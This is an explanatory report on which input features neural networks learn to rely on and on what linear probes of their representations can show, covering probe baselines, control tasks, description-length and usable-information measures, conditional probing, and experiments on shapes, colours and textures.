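# Which features neural networks prefer to learn, and what probes of their representations can and cannot explain

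## What are features, representations and probes?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which are set by training on examples. Usually, more than one property of the examples would help with the task. In a collection of animal photographs, the animal's outline, the texture of its coat and the scenery behind it may all correlate with its species. A network trained on the collection usually relies on some of these properties more than others, and that reliance determines how it classifies a photograph unlike any in the collection.

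One way to investigate this is to give the network inputs in which the useful properties point to different answers, and record which answer it gives. Another is to record the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer and work out what information about the input they carry. These internal measurements are easy to over-interpret, because the numbers can carry clear information about a property that has no effect on the output. Much of the field's vocabulary exists to distinguish information the network uses from information that is merely present in it.

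### A network that names shapes

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built a dataset for studying tasks such as naming the shape in a picture. Each picture contains one object with one of ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures. They rendered every combination 100 times, for a total of 100,000 pictures, each time rotating the object by up to 45 degrees either way and putting it at a random place in the image. Because a program generates the pictures, the researcher knows the shape, colour and texture of each one exactly and can decide which colours go with which shapes.

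The network receives a picture as a list of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the list has 150,528 entries. The network passes it through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is max(0, *z*), which leaves a positive sum *z* unchanged and turns a negative one into zero (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). Without a nonlinear function, many layers could compute no more than a single layer of weighted sums. If *x* is the picture and *a*ₖ is the list of activations in layer *k*, then *a*₀ = *x* and *a*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*a*ₖ₋₁) for each layer in turn, where *f*ₖ is the computation layer *k* performs. The last layer here has ten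 units, one for each shape, and the unit with the highest activation gives the network's answer.

The weights and biases are the adjustable numbers, and they need starting values. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (de Miranda, de Lima and Farias, 2025) explains that, without other information about the problem, the weights can be drawn at random from a normal distribution. A network with these starting values already turns every picture into activations and an answer, but the answers are no better than guesses. Researchers call it an untrained network and use it as a baseline, because anything they can read out of its activations did not come from training.

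Training then reduces the error. An objective function, or loss, measures how far the ten output values are from the correct answer. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, so the training program moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

In practice, training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of pictures, adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, and repeats this with the next batch until the average loss stops falling. The labels affect training only through the loss, and no step in the procedure specifies that the network should use shape rather than colour.

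A network with enough weights could get its training pictures right by fitting each one separately. Researchers therefore keep some pictures out of training and measure accuracy on this held-out test set.

### Features and representations

In this report, a feature is a property of an input that can be written as a function of that input. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, write this as feature value = *f*(*I*), where *I* is the input. For a picture of a red triangle, the shape function returns "triangle" and the colour function returns "red". For a sentence, a feature might be whether it is in Spanish. Lampinen et al. reserve the word for properties relevant to a task, but the definition also covers irrelevant ones, such as an object's texture when the task is to name its shape. A feature defined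 this way depends only on the input, so the triangle's colour is a feature of the picture even if no network processes it.

Other writers define features as something inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a subspace of that space, which may or may not mean anything. If a feature must be causally relevant by definition, saying that a network "has" a colour feature implies that colour affects its behaviour, which is often the point in dispute. Defining a feature as a function of the input leaves that question open, so this definition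 is better for comparing measurements. Its drawback is that someone has to think of a property before anyone can look for it.

A representation is the list of activations that one input produces in one layer. A layer with 500 units represents each picture as 500 numbers, or equivalently as a point in 500-dimensional space. The same picture has a different representation in every layer, and a thousand pictures give a cloud of a thousand points in each. The variance of the representation across inputs measures how spread out that cloud is, and equals the average squared distance of the points from their average.

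The points differ because the pictures differ in shape, colour, texture, position and rotation, so we can ask how much of the spread each property accounts for. The answer depends on the pictures as well as the network. If every object in the set is red, colour accounts for none of the spread, even if the network is very sensitive to colour. If every triangle is red and nothing else is, no analysis of the activations can separate the effect of being red from the effect of being a triangle.

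### What red triangles leave open

That last case also causes trouble in training. Suppose every triangle in the training set is red, every square is blue, and each of the other shapes also has its own colour. One network might compute the shape and name it, while another might compute the colour and name the shape that goes with it. Both get every training picture right, and the loss gives no reason to favour either.

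Ordinary test data do not help, because researchers usually draw the test set at random from the same pool as the training set, so its triangles are red too. More generally, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that many predictors do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, so a training pipeline cannot use that performance to choose among them.

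Ten shapes and ten colours make 100 combinations, of which this training set contains 10. A rule can give any of ten answers for each of the other 90, so 10⁹⁰ rules from shape and colour to an answer fit the training set perfectly. Two of them are "name the shape" and "name the shape that goes with the colour", which disagree on all 90 missing combinations. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) bases its definition of underspecification on the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions outside the training distribution.

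To find out which rule a network has learned, researchers have to test it outside that distribution, for example on a blue triangle. If the network answers "triangle", shape determined its answer on that picture, and if it answers "square", colour did. A single picture proves little, because a network may combine the two features or rely on one of them only sometimes, so researchers count the answers over many pictures in which shape and colour conflict.

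Since the labels fit both rules, which one a network learns must depend on other factors, such as how the pixels encode each feature, the architecture (the arrangement of layers and units), the random starting weights, and the details of the training procedure. A network's feature preference is its tendency to rely on one feature over another when it could use either to do the task.

In real data, a feature usually goes along with the label only some of the time. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use the word predictivity for how reliably a feature indicates the training labels. Suppose instead that only half the triangles are red, the rest take one of the other nine colours at random, and every other shape follows the same pattern with its own colour. If all ten shapes are equally common, half of the red objects are triangles. The predictivity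 of colour is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.1 if colour were unrelated to shape. The predictivity of shape is 1, because the labels are the shapes.

Predictivity is calculated by counting examples, so it doesn't measure how hard a feature is to compute. A network can get an object's colour from a patch in the middle of it, but to get the shape, it has to combine information from the whole outline, wherever the object is and however it is turned. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues use "availability" to mean how easily a network can extract a feature from the input, and they treat it as separate from predictivity.

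A shortcut is a readily available feature that predicts the label in training but fails under other conditions. Colour is a shortcut for the shape-namer if blue triangles turn up later. A network that relies on skin texture might do well on most animal photographs but mistake a wrinkled, grey, hairless cat for an elephant. Shortcuts can cause errors when test cases come from a different distribution than the training examples. Machine learning theory usually assumes that the two distributions are the same, but Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) point out in *Deep Learning for AI* that this assumption is unrealistic outside the laboratory.

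### Three questions about a trained network

After a network has finished training on shapes, we can ask three separate questions about what happened to the colour information inside it.

1. Can a researcher decode the colour from the representation?
2. How much of the representation does the colour explain?
3. Does the network use the colour?

Decoding requires a probe, which is a second, much smaller model. The researcher freezes the network's weights, runs pictures through it, collects the activations from one layer, and trains the probe to predict each picture's colour from them. A linear probe does this using only weighted sums of the activations. The probe's accuracy on held-out pictures, compared with suitable controls, measures how well colour can be decoded from that layer. The probe's labels can be unrelated to the labels used to train the network, so a researcher can probe for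 colour or texture in a network trained to name shapes.

Restricting the probe to weighted sums matters because the picture already contains the colour, so a powerful enough probe could recover it from any representation that preserves the picture. Whether a feature can be decoded therefore depends on the class of probes allowed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a representation statistically encodes a feature from the claim that a stated class of decoders can recover it.

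Explained variance is the share of a representation's variance across inputs that a feature's value accounts for. Researchers usually estimate it with a linear regression that predicts the representation from the feature, rather than the reverse. A network uses a feature if changing the feature's representation changes the output accordingly. To test this, researchers have to intervene. For example, they can change the activations that represent "red" so that they represent "blue", run the remaining layers, and see whether the answer changes to match. Joshi and colleagues stress that even an accurate probe measures an association, not the causal effect of such a change.

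A probe may detect a feature that explains little of the variance in a representation or that the network doesn't use. The probe only needs to separate the feature's trace from everything else in the representation, whereas the variance explained depends on how large that trace is, and use depends on what later layers do with it.

A made-up layer with two units shows that how well a probe can recover a feature, how much variance the feature explains and whether the network uses it are separate matters. Half the input pictures are red and half blue, and half show triangles and half squares, with every combination equally common. One unit's activation is 10 for red and −10 for blue. The other's is 1 for a triangle and −1 for a square, and only this second unit feeds into the network's answer. A linear probe can recover either feature perfectly from the sign of its unit. The total variance is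 100 + 1 = 101, so colour explains about 99 per cent of it and shape about 1 per cent. Yet reversing the sign of the shape unit always changes the answer, while reversing the sign of the colour unit never does, so ranking the features by variance would put the unused one first. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) question the assumption behind such rankings, also common in neuroscience, that the variance a signal explains is a good guide to its importance.

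The everyday verb "represent" doesn't distinguish between these questions. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) define a feature's representation as whatever part of the activations can be predicted from the feature's value, whether or not it affects behaviour. They explain that this spares them from checking causality throughout training, though they do check it in some cases. In their 2025 paper with Yuxuan Li, the same researchers lean towards a stricter usage, in which a pattern of activity is a representation only if the expected content can be reliably decoded from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "represented" for the weaker claim and asks for separate evidence that later computations use the information. A bare statement that a network "represents colour"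 may therefore mean any of several things, so it is safer to say what was measured.

"Explain" also has two senses. A feature can account for variance in a layer's activations, which we call explained variance, or it can affect the network's answers, which we call use. In the two-unit layer, colour accounts for nearly all of the variance but has no effect on the answers.

"Predictive" is more confusing, because both of its meanings come up in the same experiments. A feature can predict the label, as red predicts "triangle", and a representation can predict a feature, as when a probe recovers "red" from the activations. From here on, "predictivity" refers only to the first meaning and "decodability" only to the second. Predictivity is a property of the data, so the predictivity of colour in the careless training set is 1 whatever network is trained on it. Decodability depends on the network,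 the layer, the probe and the pictures the researcher uses. If texture varies independently of shape in a dataset, it doesn't help predict the label, but a probe may still decode it from a network that names shapes.

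## What does the accuracy of a linear probe show?

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers, because a researcher can put one at every layer of a network and take readings without disturbing the network. They worked on images, but researchers studying language arrived at a similar method at about the same time. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's review of the method, traces it to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors. A probe's accuracy is harder to interpret than a temperature, mainly because the probe must itself be trained before it can measure anything.

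### Taking a reading

Suppose we want to know how well a linear probe can decode colour from a 500-unit layer of the shape-naming network. With the network frozen, we record the 500 activations for each of a few thousand pictures, along with the colour of the object. If *h* is the list of activations, the probe computes

probabilities of the ten colours = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

*W* holds 500 weights for each colour and *b* holds one constant for each, so the probe has 5,010 adjustable numbers. The softmax function turns the ten scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. We choose *W* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability the probe gave to the correct colour). This is logistic regression, and Alain and Bengio note that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. For a numerical feature, such as the object's angle, a common choice is ridge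 regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. We then test the probe on pictures not used to fit it, and repeat the procedure for the next layer.

Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. Probes for the category had an error rate of 99 per cent on the input, 94 per cent after the first of 16 blocks of layers and 31 per cent after the last, and the error fell at almost every block in between. To keep the probes small, they averaged over positions in the image, which left 256 numbers per picture in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. The later probes therefore had more inputs, but the error also fell across blocks of the same width (from 77 to 51 per cent over the six blocks with 1,024 numbers, for example), so the size of the probes can't fully explain the drop.

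A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Belinkov asks whether 87.8 per cent is high or low, and the answer depends first on the size of the majority class. If 87 per cent of the objects are red, a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts "red" scores 87 per cent. The answer also depends on how well a probe does on an untrained network, because random layers can make a feature easier to decode. In Alain and Bengio's small digit-reading network, random layers cut a probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent.

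The comparison with a randomised network is sometimes clear-cut. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports probes that use the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, to separate true statements about animals from false ones. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, was 1.0 on the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the same model with random weights. Guessing gives 0.5. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that a result can be well above chance and still unremarkable compared with the result from a randomised network, and argues that researchers should routinely test against such a network.

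### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe trains on labelled examples, often hundreds of thousands. If the representation preserves enough detail to tell inputs apart, a flexible probe could learn almost any task from those examples, regardless of what the network had learned.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed trained and untrained models for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on). With all the labelled data, the probe on their best trained model was only about 3 percentage points more accurate than the probe on an untrained one. With 1 per cent of the data, the probe on the untrained model was less accurate than giving each word its most frequent tag. They suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words, and found that probes could identify neighbouring words better from the untrained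 model than from any trained one.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a direct test of how much a probe can memorise. They worked with ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence, and with a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and attached it to every occurrence of that word, so "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appears. These labels follow no rule of grammar. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

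selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, and it could memorise nearly everything. It may not have memorised the real tags, but its accuracy can't rule that out. The linear probe is less able to memorise, but it can still memorise a lot, as its 71.2 per cent accuracy on random tags shows. Hewitt and Liang also found that dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help, whereas shrinking the hidden layer did.

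Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6 on its second, barely above the 96.3 it scored on an untrained version. But selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover there, while probes on the second have to use something closer to part of speech.

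Two papers raise good objections to measuring a probe's quality by its selectivity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that memorise poorly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. A random tag is still a function of the word, so a representation that identifies the word also determines its tag, and control accuracy therefore depends partly on the representation.

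Control tasks also have to fit the property being probed. Belinkov notes that random tags for words suit word-level properties, but that it is less clear what to do for whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they detected more than position.

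### Counting bits instead of errors

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even though one needed far more examples to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort by treating probing as a compression problem. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations of *n* inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives a label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so labels that the probe predicts correctly and confidently need few bits. However, Bob doesn't start with a trained probe.

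In their online code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels without any model, at log₂ *K* bits each if there are *K* possible labels. Both train the probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block. Then they retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the last label. The total length is

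*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

where *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ labels and the sum runs over all the later blocks. Nobody has to send anything, because the formula needs only the probe's losses on successive blocks.

Encoding the colour labels of 1,000 pictures without a probe, when ten colours are equally common, takes 1,000 × log₂ 10, or about 3,322 bits. If a probe trained on the first 100 pictures gives the correct colour a probability of 0.9 for the other 900, the total is about 332 + 137 = 469 bits. If the probe gives all ten colours equal probability for the first 500 pictures and only then reaches 0.9, the total is about 1,737 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second code is more than three times as long. A shorter code means that a probe of the agreed kind can learn the relation between representation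 and label from fewer examples, and then predict the label well.

On ELMo's bottom layer, which represents words without their context, Voita and Titov's multilayer probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7 per cent), but the code for the random tags was much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. On the first contextual layer, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. The ranking of the two contextual layers by accuracy depended on the random seed, while the ranking by code length did not. Voita and Titov got similar results with a second code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights.

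Alice and Bob must still agree on what kind of probe to use. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, instead use a Bayesian criterion to choose the probe separately for each representation and task, balancing fit against complexity. Across 28 tasks, the best probe was sometimes linear and sometimes nonlinear, and random representations never scored higher than trained ones. They caution against equating "linear" with "easy to extract", because a linear probe can overfit and a small nonlinear one can sometimes describe the data better.

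### Can a network add information to its input?

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic problem. If probing is supposed to find out how much information a representation *R* contains about a property *T*, the natural measure is the mutual information,

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty left after seeing the representation. Now, the network computes *R* from the sentence *S* and nothing else. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, computation cannot add information, so *I*(*T*; *R*) can't exceed *I*(*T*; *S*). And if no two sentences have the same representation, which is practically certain when representations are long lists of real numbers, then someone with unlimited resources could work back from the representation to the sentence. So nothing has been lost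 either, and the two quantities are equal.

If we accept this measure, probing a language model for grammar is pointless, because we already know that an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct contains exactly as much information about parts of speech as a trained one. We also no longer need to worry that the probe learns the task itself. A probe's cross-entropy can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best probe one can find.

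Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that represents words in context, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. In theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about part of speech, because each one identifies its word, and the word determines the fastText vector. Yet the estimated gain from BERT over fastText was positive in only five of eleven languages and slightly negative in the other six. The true gain in mutual information cannot be negative, so the deep probes were measuring what they could extract from limited data rather than all the information present. Pimentel and colleagues draw much the same lesson and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

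Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just supplied one. They start from encrypted messages, which in principle contain an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Their definition therefore includes a family *V* of allowed predictors:

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log *f*(*Y* | *X*) that any *f* in *V* can reach

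*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the same quantity when the predictor does not receive *X* as input. If *V* contains every possible function, *I*ᵥ is ordinary mutual information. If *V* is smaller, computation on *X* can increase *I*ᵥ, as decrypting a message does.

For example, suppose a layer has two units, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the feature is whether they agree. The layer determines the feature, so the mutual information is one bit. But neither unit alone helps predict the feature, and the best logistic regression on the pair gives every case a probability of one half, so the information usable by a linear probe is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two activations, a linear probe on the product is always right. The usable information has risen to one bit, while the mutual information has not changed.

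Alain and Bengio had made the same point informally in 2016 by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of the image file. The printout contains more information, but only the picture helps someone who needs to escape the lion. The same point explains why, in their ResNet-50 results, categories were easier to decode from deeper layers, even though those layers could not contain more information about the categories than earlier ones. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show that a probe's cross-entropy estimates how much information that type of probe can use, and conclude that estimating mutual information was never the goal.

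This reply seems right, but it requires a justification for the chosen family of probes. A reasonable argument for linear probes is that each unit in the next layer also begins by taking a weighted sum, so the next layer could pick up in a single step any feature that a linear probe can read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) emphasises that usable information also depends on direction. How well a representation predicts a feature can differ from how well the feature predicts the representation, whereas mutual information is the same both ways.

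### Reading one feature through another

An accurate probe may not be detecting the feature we named. Most English words are usually used as one part of speech, so a probe that recovers only the word's identity will do well at predicting part of speech. A common remedy is to probe a baseline, such as context-free word vectors, and subtract its score from the representation's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues show why this can mislead. For example, a representation that encodes part of speech only for the 10 per cent of cases that the word alone doesn't determine might score 30 per cent by itself, against 90 per cent for the baseline. Subtraction then gives −60, even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

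Their method, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes. If *B* is the baseline vector and *R* the representation, one probe sees the two joined together and the other sees *B* joined to a list of zeros:

conditional score = performance on [*B*; *R*] − performance on [*B*; 0]

In the imaginary case, the representation adds 100 − 90 = 10 points. For ELMo, ordinary subtraction put the usable information about part of speech at 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent drop came from word identity becoming harder to recover. Similarly, in RoBERTa, a deeper language model, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the portion that depends on context persisted into much later layers. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

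Conditioning works only if the two features do not always occur together. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed the language model Qwen3-14B for the type of reasoning a question calls for. They took 250 questions of each type, with deductive questions from one benchmark, inductive questions from a second and abductive questions (which ask for the best explanation) from a third. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. The benchmark labels divided the questions in the same way as the reasoning labels, so an identical probe for the source benchmark also scored 100 per cent.

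Sahoo and colleagues then used ridge regression to remove from the activations whatever the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response could predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, where guessing gives 33.3, and they concluded that the separation was entirely due to format. The experiment doesn't show this, because each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark. Removing everything linked to the source therefore also removed everything linearly linked to the type of reasoning, and accuracy would have collapsed even if the model represented reasoning types perfectly. They acknowledge in their limitations that this step may discard genuine signal. Their additional evidence includes an intervention on at most 15 questions, which is too few to be conclusive. The study does establish that this common design can't distinguish reasoning from format.

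Researchers can address this problem by changing the data. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes a probe for moral content tested on pairs of sentences that share the same morally loaded verb, so the verb can't be used to tell them apart. The probe still worked, and scored 0.85 on sentence constructions left out of its training. Where researchers can't match the inputs so closely, they can at least measure how well surface features of the text predict the label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports probes for the capabilities that a request requires, tested on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes got all three parts of the label right 60.45 per cent of the time, compared with 35.91 to 38.64 per cent for classifiers that used word counts, short word sequences or sentence embeddings. This rules out those cues, but others may remain.

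### What a score licenses

A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative result as weak evidence that a property is absent, since it shows only that a linear probe could not find the property at the chosen point in the network. The network may represent the property nonlinearly or in directions shared with many other features, or the researcher may have described the property incorrectly.

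The last of these happened with a network trained on the board game Othello, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes. Linear probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling whether a disc was black or white, but 99 per cent accurate at telling whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Ownership and whose turn it is together determine a disc's colour, just as the two units above determined agreement, but a linear probe can't combine them.

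A high score with good controls supports a specific claim. For example, a linear probe trained on 5,000 pictures might identify colour from the third layer of the shape-naming network with 95 per cent accuracy on new pictures, compared with 60 per cent for the same method on an untrained network. If shape and texture vary independently of colour in the test set, we could conclude from these invented figures that training made colour more accessible to a linear readout of that layer, for pictures of that kind. Colour might still take up little of the layer, and the network might not use it to name shapes.

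## Which feature does a network learn when several predict the label?

To study which features networks prefer, researchers train a network on data in which two features always predict the same label, such as a training set in which every triangle is red. They then test it on inputs where the features disagree or where only one of them is informative.

### Putting a number on preference

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, generated black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels in three classes, with two cues in each image. One cue was a pattern of 27 pixels, spread evenly in the first class, concentrated in the centre in the second and in the corner in the third. The other was a set of three symbols, also made of 27 pixels: one plus sign and two crosses, two plus signs and one cross, or three plus signs. Either cue was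 enough to identify the class. Small networks trained on one cue alone reached 99.25 per cent accuracy on patterns and 100 per cent on symbols. But a network trained on both cues scored 96.17 per cent on images with only the pattern and 33.26 per cent on images with only the symbols, which is no better than guessing.

A simple preference score is the difference between two such accuracies:

preference for A over B = accuracy when only A is informative − accuracy when only B is informative

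With three equally common classes, a network that relies entirely on A scores about 67 points (100 − 33), and one that relies entirely on B scores −67. Wolnitza and Dellen's network scored 63 in favour of the pattern. They then trained another on data in which 23 per cent of the images had the wrong pattern for their class:

| Training images | Pattern only (%) | Symbols only (%) | Preference for pattern |
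|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues always right | 96.2 | 33.3 | 62.9 |
| Pattern wrong in 23% | 77.4 | 85.0 | −7.6 |

The second network had learned to use both the symbols and the pattern. A score near zero can also mean that a network uses neither feature, so the two accuracies should be reported along with their difference.

The score also depends on how the researcher makes a feature uninformative. Wolnitza and Dellen left one cue out, which makes the test images look different from the training images, and that difference alone can cause errors. The accuracy of their network trained only on patterns fell from 99 to 79 per cent when symbols appeared beside the patterns.

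The alternative is to keep both features in every test input but shuffle the values of one across inputs, so that it no longer predicts the label. This tests which feature the network follows when both are present. When the features indicate different classes, the network's answer can match only one of them, so with *K* equally common classes its accuracies on the two features can't add up to more than 1 + 1/*K*, or 133 per cent for three classes. The second network in the table reached a total of 162 per cent, which was possible only because each test image contained just one of the features. That test measured whether the network could use each feature alone.

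Both versions measure behaviour. Another approach is to train a probe for each feature, using pictures in which the two features vary independently. Comparing the probes' accuracies shows which feature is easier to decode, but the network's predictions need not follow that feature. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes this point about photographs, where a prediction that follows texture does not imply that shape information is absent.

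### What two redundant features leave behind

Hermann and Lampinen used decoding to study networks trained on pictures. They used the coloured, textured shapes of their Trifeature dataset, as well as Navon figures. In a Navon figure, small copies of one letter form a different, larger letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Each of the 26 × 25 = 650 possible pairs appears in five positions, which gives 3,250 images.

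Hermann and Lampinen trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. AlexNet ends with several fully connected layers, in which each unit receives every activation from the layer before. In the first experiments, only one feature determined the label and the others varied independently. They held back three values of each irrelevant feature for validation, so a network trained to name colours might be tested on squares, triangles and circles it had never seen in training.

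Probes could decode all the features from the upper layers of untrained networks. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. On the Navon figures, where guessing gives 4.3 per cent accuracy, probes identified each letter with more than 60 per cent accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25 per cent from ResNet-50.

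Hermann and Lampinen call a feature "enhanced" if it is more decodable after training than before, and "suppressed" if it is less decodable. Training enhanced the target feature unless its decodability was already at the maximum. It partly suppressed the other features, which could still be decoded above chance. So a probe that decodes texture from a network trained to name shapes is detecting what remains of a feature that training partly suppressed.

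When shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet and shape was much less so. In two of the three layers probed, shape was even less decodable than before training. When shape and texture each predicted the label perfectly, shape was more decodable than texture, and in the last convolutional layer texture was less decodable than before training. In ResNet-50, too, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape was more decodable than texture.

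In both pairs, the winner was therefore the feature that had been easier to decode before training. This is suggestive, but Hermann and Lampinen tested only two pairs, leaving out colour with texture. If the winners were random, both would match the untrained order a quarter of the time. Two architectures gave the same results, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though both were trained on the same kind of pictures. These visual experiments also did not test which feature determined the networks' answers when the two conflicted.

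In a further experiment, one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second matched the label with a probability between 0.1, which means no relation, and 0.9. Training usually left the second feature unchanged or suppressed it, by roughly the same amount at most levels of correlation. A feature that matched the label 70 per cent of the time was about as decodable after training as one unrelated to it. Hermann and Lampinen had expected the second feature to become more decodable as the probability rose, but training enhanced it only at 0.9, and only slightly.

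### An easy feature against a more reliable one

In those experiments, at least one feature always predicted the label correctly. Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would rely on an easier feature that was less accurate. They used lists of 32 bits instead of pictures. The first 16 bits contained a linear feature, which a weighted sum can extract, and the other 16 contained an XOR feature.

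XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and 0 if the bits are equal. No weighted sum can compute it, as with the agreement between two units discussed earlier. Suppose *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* were positive exactly when the XOR of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would require *w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0, and adding these gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) would require *b* ≤ 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0, and adding these gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0, a contradiction. A network therefore needs a hidden layer to compute XOR. For example, one hidden unit can detect that at least one bit is 1 and another that both are, and the output can subtract the second from the first.

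Hermann and Lampinen fixed the predictivity of an XOR feature at 0.9, varied a linear feature's predictivity from 0.5 to 1, and trained a five-layer network on 256 examples. To measure the network's reliance on each feature, they tested it on data in which the other feature was unpredictive. The network relied on XOR when the linear feature was a poor predictor, but it already preferred the linear feature at a predictivity of 0.8, when XOR was still more predictive.

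This preference for the linear feature lowers accuracy when XOR is more predictive. If the linear feature has a predictivity of 0.8 and XOR 0.9, they disagree on 26 per cent of inputs (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and XOR is right on 69 per cent of those (0.18 / 0.26). The most accurate rule is therefore to follow XOR every time. A network that follows the linear feature instead is right 80 per cent of the time rather than 90.

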